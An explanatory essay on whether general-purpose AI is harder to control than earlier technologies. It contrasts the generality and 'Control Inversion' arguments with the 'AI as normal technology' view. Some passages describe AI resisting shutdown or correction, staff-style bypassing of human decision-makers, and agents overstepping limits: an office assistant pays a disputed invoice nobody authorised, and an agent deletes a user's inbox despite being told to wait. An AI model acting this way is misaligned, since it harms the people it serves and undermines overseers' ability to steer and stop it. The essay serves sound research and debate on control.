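# Is AI controllable? Whether acting across many domains makes general-purpose AI harder to control than earlier technologies

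## What it means to control a technology, and what makes an AI general-purpose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, planning a route or writing software. AI is controllable if the people who make and use these systems can get the behaviour they want and stop behaviour they do not want. The question of control rarely arises with most technologies, because a driver can steer a car, a factory worker can switch off a lathe, and a manufacturer can redesign a dangerous toaster.

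Some researchers think AI breaks with this pattern once it becomes general-purpose, meaning that one system can do many different kinds of task without anyone rebuilding or retraining it for each. Their case, the generality argument, is roughly that a system acting on its own across many kinds of task will meet situations nobody listed in advance and choose its own ways of handling them, so people cannot steer it as they steered earlier machines. Others reply that AI is still a tool, or that people could control it if they built it differently. Much of the dispute depends on words that the participants use in different senses, especially "control" and "general-purpose".

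### Directing, correcting and stopping

Control here means the ability to direct what a system does, correct it and stop it. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A person who lights a firework directs it once, but then can't correct or stop it. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake but can't choose the route. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, take a similar definition from research on company boards, which describes control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

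Engineers mostly use "control" in a narrower sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes it as regulating a running system so that it keeps producing the desired outcome despite disturbances, often through feedback. For example, a thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off.

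People usually assume that controlling a system depends on being able to predict what it will do or when it will fail. Giving an order makes sense only if the person expects a certain behaviour to follow. Correcting a fault requires some idea of normal behaviour and of what effect the correction will have. Stopping a system seems to require less, since an off switch works even on a machine that nobody understands, but whoever holds the switch still has to know when to use it and whether stopping is safe at that moment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

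It is less obvious how much foresight control requires. A thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast, because it has a sensor and heating reliably warms a room. Citing early work in control theory, Manheim and Homewood say that control requires a known system and sufficient feedback. Their example is the fuel injector pump in a car engine, which works far too fast for a person to watch. Engineers therefore describe the relevant parts and every relevant scenario beforehand, set limits and have the machinery enforce them. Manheim and Homewood think that designing such limits becomes impossible if the context changes or if nobody has bounded what the system may do, at least until someone produces reliable models of the world that support provable claims. Much of the argument about general-purpose AI depends on this strong claim.

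### Control and oversight

A company can promise "human oversight" of its AI without promising control. Oversight means watching and reviewing what a system does, and it need not include the power to change anything in time. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two by timing and level. Control acts on the system itself, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment, and oversight when it finds the fraud a week later and reverses the payment. Oversight is good enough there because payments can be reversed, but car crashes can't be.

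Some oversight happens before a system is released. A firm may hire people to attack the system and look for faults (known as red-teaming), or install an alarm that alerts a person when something looks odd. Neither prevents harm unless somebody can act on the finding, so on this account all preventive oversight depends on control. Casper and Mindermann similarly distinguish control from oversight, listing "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles for managing AI agents.

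The boundary can depend on how one defines the system. For example, a manager can describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end as a machine plus an outside reviewer, or as one system that includes a person. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management but insist that it has practical effects. They are also wary of the phrase "human in the loop". Sometimes the person only approves what the machine has already computed, with no real room to decide otherwise. Sometimes harm happens faster than a person can react. The person may also not understand what they are seeing. When a language model rewrites part of a large program, tests can check the result, but someone watching the edits live often cannot tell what they will do, and even the program's developers may not know. Safeguards that once worked can also fail when the system is used differently. If a self-driving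 car's safety plan relies on an adult taking the wheel, the car loses that safeguard when a parent sends children to school in it alone.

### One order, four kinds of control

An AI system can obey an order in different ways. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control by what an AI does with a human's wishes. The paper's example is a passenger in a self-driving car who calls out "Please stop the car!" The table adds a second order, "Get me to the airport fast", to show how the four kinds apply when the order names a result.

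| Kind of control | "Please stop the car!" | "Get me to the airport fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The car drives as fast as its engine allows |
| Implicit | The car stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The car takes the quickest route that is legal and safe |
| Aligned, or intention-based | The car infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop | The car infers that there is a flight to catch and heads for the right terminal |
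| Delegated | Without any order, the car stops at a gym because a workout would do the passenger good | Without any order, the car decides whether the passenger should travel at all |

Uuk and colleagues prefer "intention-based" to Yampolskiy's "aligned" because "alignment" already has a wider meaning in AI research, where an aligned system is one that pursues the objectives some party intends. They also distinguish alignment from control. A system with the wrong objectives might still be under control if the safeguards around it are strong enough, though researchers dispute whether any safeguards would be enough for a highly capable system.

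The order "Stop the car" specifies an action, while "Get me to the airport fast" leaves the means open, and following it literally would be useless or dangerous. Orders to general-purpose systems tend to be open in this way, which pushes their makers away from explicit control. According to Uuk and colleagues, giving a system more latitude to interpret requests avoids the harms of literal obedience and of obeying harmful orders, but it also makes the system's behaviour harder to foresee and therefore to control. They count a failure of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control, and they set aside explicit and delegated control because each has serious problems of its own. Yampolskiy goes further and contends that none of these options gives people both safety and control.

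However, the scheme classifies systems by how they take direction and mostly leaves out whether people can correct or stop them. A car that drives its passenger to the gym unasked may still have a working brake pedal. Yampolskiy describes delegated control as the AI being in charge, but that follows only if the passenger cannot overrule it.

### Who is in control

Control could also belong to someone other than the passenger. A developer trains an AI model, another firm may build a product on it, a user gives the orders, and society lives with the results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on a different company's model. If that chatbot refuses a customer's request because of how the developer trained it, the developer's control is working and the customer has less control. Uuk and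 colleagues acknowledge this effect and define loss of control from the developer's side. Yampolskiy states the conflict more bluntly: "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it."

Control of a model can also pass from its developer to its users. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. A user can then retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer generally has no oversight of what happens next. Casper and Mindermann divide responsibility for AI agents among developers, deploying firms, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability alone.

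Society can lose control of AI even if every firm can still shut down its own systems. Researchers call the loss of control passive when people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or because competitors are doing it, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. A developer can therefore control its product while society cannot control the industry, and people who disagree about whether AI is controllable sometimes mean control by different parties.

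### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

Economists used "general-purpose" in their own sense well before current AI systems existed. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, applied it to technologies that matter to a whole economy; electricity is the standard example. Jovanovic and Rousseau, restating their criteria, say that such a technology should spread to most sectors, keep getting better and so lower costs for its users, and give rise to inventions that build on it.

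People use electricity, however, through devices that are each designed and tested for one job, such as washing machines and lamps. In AI, "general-purpose" describes the system itself. Bengio and colleagues use the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same chatbot can summarise a contract and then write computer code without an engineer adapting it in between. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess.

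An AI system can be general-purpose in both senses, but neither sense implies the other. Casper and Mindermann compare frontier AI with electricity and the internet because it is spreading into most industries, which is the economists' sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that breadth of ability does not by itself transform an economy. The AI sense is the one that matters for control, because a system with broad abilities can do a particular job without anyone first designing an appliance for it, as someone had to with electricity.

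The AI meaning of "general-purpose" is also imprecise. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to various tasks. Someone who requires a system to do different kinds of work without adaptation would probably call it narrow.

### From a language model to an agent

Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They feed an enormous amount of text to a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections until the model gets better at its training task. Further training then shapes how it responds to people. Unlike older software, a large language model has no list of rules to verify. Yampolskiy points out that a program that plays tic-tac-toe, for example, can be verified in its source code and is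 fully controllable.

By itself, such a model only turns text into more text. Developers add other software to make it into something people can use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and other parts. Developers call the added software scaffolding when it lets the model plan, use tools and pursue a goal, and the combined system is an AI agent. Suppose an office manager wants cheaper printer paper.

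1. The manager types the goal in ordinary language. The scaffolding passes it to the model, together with a description of the available tools, say a web browser and an email account.
2. The model produces text that ends either in an answer or in a request to use a tool, for example a search for paper prices.
3. The scaffolding reads the request and runs the search.
4. The scaffolding adds the search results to the text that the model receives.
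5. The model produces its next request in the light of those results, perhaps an email to a supplier, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffolding cuts it off.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reacting to the results. Nobody wrote out the steps in the example. If the supplier's website is down, the model may try another supplier or email the old one, and the manager may learn of it only afterwards. Casper and Mindermann see the main difference from earlier generative AI as agents' ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A chatbot can recommend a supplier, but a person still has to place the order.

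An obvious place to add control is between the model's request and the running of the tool. The scaffolding can hold each request until a person approves it, or block some kinds of request. If the firm removes the approval step, the agent becomes more autonomous even though the model is unchanged.

### Generality, autonomy and capability

Generality is the breadth of tasks and situations in which a system can act competently. Autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out steps without a person directing or approving each one. Capability, how well it does a given task, is a further matter. Public discussion often treats all of this as a single scale of "more advanced AI", and that is a mistake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four separate dimensions, which include goal complexity and what they call efficacy, the power to perceive and change an environment,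 weighted by how much that environment matters. Their ratings for four systems were these:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot released in 2022 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

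The ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgments, and a 3 for autonomy is not comparable to a 3 for generality. Still, the four systems differ clearly. The Waymo car has the most autonomy but can do little except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 covers many subjects but needs a person's input at every step. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go but cannot play even a closely related game. Claude with tools gets the same generality rating as ChatGPT-3.5 and higher ratings on everything else. Part of that gap comes from better reasoning, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that adding tools can change the profile of the same model, so a rating applies to a particular set-up and may change with the next update.

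Autonomy has a second sense. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, quotes the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perceptions and learning. A washing machine runs for an hour with nobody directing it, but it has almost no autonomy in this sense because its designer decided beforehand what it would do. This sense is more relevant to prediction than the first, because the more a system's behaviour depends on what it has learned and perceived, the less its designer can predict from the design.

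Autonomy is not the opposite of control in either sense, although researchers sometimes come close to treating it that way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly, and that full autonomy entails the loss of control by the person or group the system acts for. Taken as a definition, that would settle part of the dispute in advance. Whether anyone directs each step is a separate question from whether anyone could intervene. Nobody approves the individual pulses of a fuel injector, yet engineers control it very well because they could write down in advance everything it would need to do.

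## The case that acting across many domains makes AI hard to control

The generality argument is about machines that, unlike a fuel injector, will have to do things nobody can write down in advance. Part of the argument is much older than general-purpose AI and began as a worry about speed.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who hold this belief tend to assume that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it does.

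Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple version scores each possible move by a weighted set of factors, such as the pieces it would win or lose and how freely its remaining pieces could move. A learning version periodically stops to review the record of past games and find which weights went best with winning. The programmer chooses the factors but not the final weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them.

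Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine, but they may understand it only after it has finished. A driver with working brakes still hits a wall if he sees it too late. Stopping a machine also takes information, and Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the brain receives no signal about the position of the limbs. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

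Some of these examples support the warning better than others. A checkers program that beats its programmer harms nobody, because it can only play checkers, whatever it learns. The bottle factory does real damage, but slowly enough that a monthly stock report would have saved the business. Wiener makes a good case that learning and speed can put a machine beyond its operator's control for a while, but he says less about machines that can do many different things.

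### From listing behaviours to checking aims

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky consider the safety problems of an AI that works in one domain fairly easy to imagine. They describe an AI that operates across many new contexts as "a qualitatively different class of problem".

The argument starts from ordinary engineering. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine what could go wrong inside it, such as a valve failing or the core overheating, and build it so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe. The designers of a toaster consider what the heating element will do to bread. They know the toaster is for making toast, but nothing inside it represents that purpose, so if someone puts in a cloth, the toaster heats it and the cloth may catch fire.

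Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, breaks this pattern. Its programmers couldn't have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many. Even if they could, the program would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. So they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they could still predict that those moves would tend to lead to a won game. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it concerns where the moves lead.

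A general system also needs a non-local criterion, but one that is much harder to specify. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and nobody could briefly describe them all by mentioning only the actions. For the same reason, a list of actions won't capture good behaviour across thousands of contexts, some of which no human has met. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the requirement has to mention consequences, along the lines of "do things whose results don't harm people". A design can meet that requirement only if the system itself works out what its actions will lead to, which a toaster can't do. A further difficulty, which they don't dwell on, is that nobody has defined harm as exactly as the rules of chess define a win.

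Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that engineers "must verify what the system is trying to do", because engineers can't confirm that a general system will behave safely in every context. They admit that this sounds odd, like an engineer promising that a new aeroplane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. But they see no other guarantee available for a general intelligence, and they add that this one is worth something only if the checking procedure would never pass an unsafe system.

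However, they don't claim that people cannot control general AI. Inspecting the design might confirm that the system looks for ethical solutions, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find. On this view, people can no longer get assurance by predicting the system's behavior and need to get it by inspecting the design, which nobody could do in 2014.

Extensive testing may not solve the problem. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that when a system can do many things, its users have a reason to employ it in more and more settings, whereas people rarely find new uses for a toaster. Engineers therefore struggle to write a valid specification for such a system or to build a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that resembles its eventual use. The post also warns that if an agent becomes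 more powerful or more general over time, harmless early results may be a poor sign of its long-term safety.

### Scope, behaviour and results

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. A chess program can surprise its opponent, and even its programmers, without being out of control. Aguirre therefore distinguishes three things that people might try to predict about a system: its scope (the range of domains in which it applies), its behaviour (the sort of thing it does there) and its results (its actual outputs).

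| System | Scope | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Generally as designed | Generally as designed | Can be unpredictable |
| Narrow AI | Predictable | Predictable | Can be unpredictable |
| General-purpose AI | Can be unpredictable | Can be unpredictable | Can be unpredictable |

A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it does nothing but play chess. By contrast, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 to produce text, and it turned out to have abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre's explanation is that the training text contains the products of many different tasks, and a network has to learn something about those tasks to predict the text well.

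Narrow AI can still go badly wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage program turns down black applicants even though it has no data on their race, perhaps because it uses their addresses. If the program is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. But the program only assesses mortgage applications, so an investigator knows where to look and can submit applications from ten equally qualified people to see whom it accepts.

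Aguirre remarks that predictable scope and behaviour are just another way to define narrow AI, so that row of the table is true by definition. The substantive claim is in the last row, and Aguirre gives several reasons for it. In general, nobody can tell what an algorithm will do without running it, the outputs of AI systems contain some randomness, and training can produce abilities that nobody expected. But chess programs also have to be run to see what they will do, and dice-rolling apps also have random outputs. The case against general-purpose AI therefore has to rest mostly on unexpected abilities, which Aguirre also considers particularly important for safety.

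The claim applies to AI as developers build it now. Aguirre thinks developers could in principle build systems with guaranteed limits, and proposes "tool AI" for that reason.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. A version that draws on all of them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To steer a technology, people have to foresee well enough what it will do.
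2. Earlier technologies allowed this, because each did few things, in situations that designers could list.
3. General-purpose AI acting on its own meets situations that nobody listed and chooses its own means in them.
4. No other method gives people equivalent control.
5. So the usual assumption that people can steer the technologies they make fails for general-purpose AI acting on its own.

The first premise depends on what "well enough" means. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, yet nobody thinks they had lost control of it. They knew what sort of thing it would do and that the worst outcome was a lost game. The premise can reasonably require only that kind of foresight.

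Aguirre gives the plainest statement of the second premise in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a later chapter of the same essay. A car or toaster that does something unwanted is malfunctioning, he writes, whereas AI is opaque, unpredictable and "grown rather than designed". He adds that engineers who create a new aeroplane come to understand aeroplanes better, while developers can create a more powerful AI system without understanding AI any better. The burning cloth complicates this premise a little, because the toaster's designers didn't list the cloth either. The accident stays small because a toaster can only heat whatever is in it, so the machine's limited range of responses may matter more than whether its designers listed every situation.

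The third premise combines two conditions, that a system meets situations nobody listed in advance and that it chooses its own means. Neither is very alarming alone. A toaster meets unlisted situations but responds to all of them in the same way, and Deep Blue chooses its own means but only among legal chess moves. The argument is strongest when both conditions hold, because a general-purpose agent may respond to an unforeseen situation in a way that nobody predicted.

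Even so, a system's behaviour can be predictable in a situation that nobody listed in advance. A taxi driver meets new situations every week, and passengers can still tell roughly what the driver will do. People who make the generality argument therefore also need to claim that a system's behaviour in familiar situations is a poor guide to its behaviour in new ones. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true of only some general-purpose systems.

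The argument needs the fourth premise unless steering strictly requires foresight. If it does, and nobody can foresee what the system will do, the conclusion follows without the fourth premise. But the thermostat works by feedback, which is a reason to doubt that foresight is strictly required. It is safer to say that people have usually steered technologies by foresight, and the fourth premise then has to rule out every substitute for it.

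One substitute for predicting a system's actions is to watch it and stop it in time, though Wiener thought this would often fail. Another is to verify its aims, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommend, though they have no method for doing it. A third is to set the conditions under which it acts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, suggests that as automation spreads, people's agency may depend less on approving each action and more on keeping authority over objectives, operating boundaries and procedures for intervening. If such boundaries hold, people have a good deal of control over a system even when they can't predict its individual actions. Critics therefore have most reason to attack the fourth premise.

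### A chess engine and an office assistant

Suppose a company has a chess engine and an AI office assistant. The assistant can use email, a calendar and the company's payment account. A manager tells it to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to next week and to sort out whatever depends on it. The supplier agrees to Tuesday on the condition that the company first pays an overdue invoice. The assistant pays it and books a room for Tuesday. But the finance department was withholding that payment because the goods had arrived broken.

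To control the chess engine, the manager only needs to foresee that it will return a legal move, and probably a strong one. Nobody can list all the positions it might face, but the rules of chess cover them all, and a short program can check whether a move is legal. The engine chooses how to pursue a win, but it can only do so by making chess moves. If the manager closes the program halfway through a game, nothing outside the board has changed.

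The assistant has no such rulebook, because "whatever depends on it" could mean almost anything in the company. The manager could have foreseen the mistake only by thinking of an unpaid invoice while rearranging a meeting. Nobody told the assistant to pay anything. It used the payment account to achieve the result, and each step was sensible given what it had read. A limit on the size of payments wouldn't have helped if the invoice was small, because the problem was that the invoice was disputed.

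The substitutes for foresight don't work much better. The manager can stop the assistant at any time, but the money has gone by the time they do, which is Wiener's problem on a small scale. Inspecting the assistant's aims would have revealed nothing wrong, because it was trying to do what the manager had asked. The manager could insist on approving every step, but would then have to read the emails and check the invoice, which is most of the work. After a few weeks of good suggestions, the manager might stop reading them carefully. Aguirre worries about this, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

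The company could have withheld the payment account or required a second signature, as many companies do with new employees. A defender of the argument would reply that the assistant will make its next mistake by email, perhaps by offering the supplier a discount or an apology with legal consequences. This is probably right, but each restriction still reduces the damage a mistake can do. The manager in the story could also still switch the assistant off.

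### "Control Inversion"

In a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that humanity is on course to build superintelligence, which means AI that goes well beyond the best human experts across almost all kinds of thinking. Aguirre argues that people would not be able to control such AI and might be unable to switch it off.

The essay defines "meaningful human control" by five requirements: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This definition demands more than the ability to direct, correct and stop a system, because it also requires understanding. Requiring all five makes the essay's conclusion easier to reach, since meaningful control fails if any one of them does. Someone who would settle for firm boundaries and a working off switch would need to know whether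 those two would fail.

Aguirre gives three arguments that they would not have meaningful control:

- **Conflict.** Control is adversarial, so it sets people against a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Aguirre thinks people would lose whatever constraints they started with.
- **Incommensurability.** Even if the system's aims matched people's perfectly, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless.
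- **Circumstances.** Developers are racing one another, businesses save money by delegating to AI, and AI systems may spread on their own. All of this undermines whatever controls exist.

An analogy with a slow chief executive illustrates the second argument. For every hour the executive experiences, the company experiences 50. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A decision that takes the executive ten minutes holds the company up for more than eight hours. In *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2025) describes how the staff, though they mean well, find ways to bypass their boss and gradually transfer decisions to themselves so that the company can run at its own speed. Clark finds this "quite persuasive".

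The analogy works well partly because it doesn't require anyone to rebel. The executive is in trouble because the company is fast and can also do almost anything while the executive sleeps. Speed alone wouldn't cause this trouble. Fuel injectors are fast too, and ten weeks of unsupervised work would be no cause for concern if the company could only inject fuel.

The essay's conclusion is also more conditional than its phrase "fundamentally uncontrollable" suggests. Aguirre allows that superintelligence might be technically controllable if developers built systems with formal proofs about their behaviour and expanded those systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities and practices.

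### What generality adds and what superhuman ability adds

Aguirre writes that AI absorbs more power as it becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous". *Control Inversion* treats these properties together, but they cause different problems for control.

| Obstacle to control | Does it depend on generality? | Does it depend on superhuman ability? |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets a situation nobody listed and finds its own response | Yes | No |
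| Tests cover too few of the system's eventual uses | Yes | No |
| People intervene too late | No | Only on speed |
| People can't judge whether its decisions are good | No | Yes, in the domain concerned |
| The system defends itself against correction or shutdown | Yes | It must at least be able to beat the safeguards |
| Competition pushes people to delegate to it | No, though generality widens the pressure | No |

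The office assistant paid the wrong invoice with no more than a clerk's ability. Greater ability might have helped, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky's requirement applies to a system that can work out the consequences of its actions. A more capable assistant might have asked the finance department why the invoice was overdue. Making a general system more capable can therefore remove some of the problems that come from generality while creating others.

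Competitive pressure doesn't depend on superhuman ability either. Aguirre's examples are students, artists and programmers who already feel forced to use AI because others do. So Aguirre's third argument applies to much weaker systems than the first two do, although it describes people giving control away.

Superhuman ability seems to matter most for resisting shutdown. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* predicts that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and defend itself against interference. It also quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. But superhuman ability in one domain isn't enough to resist shutdown. Deep Blue was better than any human at chess, but anyone could have unplugged it, because its skill at chess gave it no way to stop them. To resist, a system needs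 to be good at several other things, such as breaking into computers, obtaining money and persuading people. The strongest claims in *Control Inversion* therefore depend on generality as well as superhuman ability.

The conclusion is weaker for a system that is general and autonomous but not superhuman. Such a system would sometimes surprise people, and they would sometimes intervene too late, but they could still switch it off and change it afterwards. This loss of control is serious when the harm is irreversible, but tolerable when the harm can be undone, as with a mistaken purchase that can be refunded.

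## The case that AI remains a tool people can steer

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this needs no technical breakthrough, though they accept much of the generality argument. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable indefinitely, and they doubt that anyone can foresee its effects on society.

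"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that people and organisations will decide what it does. The term includes technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. The paper presents its view as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation, which makes it awkward to test. If people lost control of AI, the prediction might have been wrong, or people might have ignored the recommendation.

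### Breaking the link between capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has muddled the debate, so they use "capability" and "power" instead, defining power as the ability to change one's environment. In these terms, the fear about AI is that rising capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to loss of control.

People could break this chain at either link. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will end up powerful whatever anyone does, so they work on the second link by trying to make powerful systems pursue the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the first link by limiting the power people give AI. Withholding the payment account from the office assistant would have been one such limit.

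This works only if capable systems can't take power for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern humans have roughly the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. They consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it. They grant that machines are faster, but they think speed matters in few real tasks. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build tightly limited automatic tools for the fast parts, and people control the whole system. This partly answers Wiener's worry about speed, but these tools, like the fuel injector, are narrow.

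In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the human who uses it. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the critic, the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed. The critic replies that speed was not the obstacle in predicting protein structures, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

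Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person teamed with a chess machine can hardly do better than defer to it. That person can still refuse to play the machine's move, but isn't steering in any useful sense.

### Earning trust on small tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hand over important tasks only after a system has done well on less important ones. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, and nobody will put it in charge of a factory. They regard this gradual handover as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

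They have some evidence that organisations are cautious. They looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old models. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds a survey of American doctors. Most used AI, but often for chores like transcribing notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but in November 2026 Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found people's adoption of generative AI ordinary and even boring.

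Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to have a financial reason to control their AI systems, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. They allow for exceptions. A firm may be able to push the cost of its accidents onto others, in which case regulators have to step in. A firm may also be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would do little to make up for the harm it caused. They think their account fits self-driving cars well but social media badly.

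The critic replies that AI companies are racing, and that even a company that cares about safety may accept errors in exchange for speed. The business argument seems strongest where the firm running the AI loses money from the AI's mistakes and notices them soon. This is true of the office assistant's employer, which lost its own money and whose finance department will complain. A company whose agent damages somebody else's computers may neither lose money nor notice the damage soon.

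### When the small tasks mislead

This filter works only if a system's performance on small tasks is a fair guide to its performance on large ones. People who make the generality argument believe it is not, so the two sides disagree here about a matter of fact.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples weakens their argument. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why cautious sectors are slow to adopt complicated models, but the tool had passed its tests and reached patients. It was also a narrow tool, which suggests that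 misleading tests are a problem for machine learning generally, and that general-purpose systems may just have more ways to run into it.

A more direct test comes from OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can act there without waiting for instructions. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reported that it spread quickly in the months after its release in November 2025, as developers and IT workers were giving such agents access to their files and online accounts. Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, did roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a careful adopter. *OpenClaw Wiped a Security Researcher's Inbox After She Told It No* (2026) reports that she tried the agent on a test inbox for days, with an instruction not to act until told to, and then used it on her real email. It began deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from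 her phone and had to run to the computer.

The real inbox was much bigger than the test one. When an agent's working text grows too long, the software compresses it, and here the compression kept the task but lost the instruction to ask first. Yue had tested the agent on the right kind of task, but on too small a scale to trigger the fault. The filter limited the damage, because she had given the agent an inbox and not, say, a hospital's records, but it didn't help her find out beforehand that the agent was unfit for the job.

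The filter also depends on organisations' managers, lawyers and purchasing departments, and a person with a laptop can bypass them all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that criminals can do harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Enthusiasts who mean no harm seem able to bypass organisations too.

Software engineering is the best example for the view that people can steer AI, because no other field has adopted AI so fast. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. AI now writes most of the code, but people still do most of the deciding and delivering, which have become larger parts of the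 job. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked what would stop AI from taking over those parts too within three, five or ten years, and Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics. Accountability also doesn't guarantee control, because an engineer can be answerable for a program without having read it closely enough to correct it.

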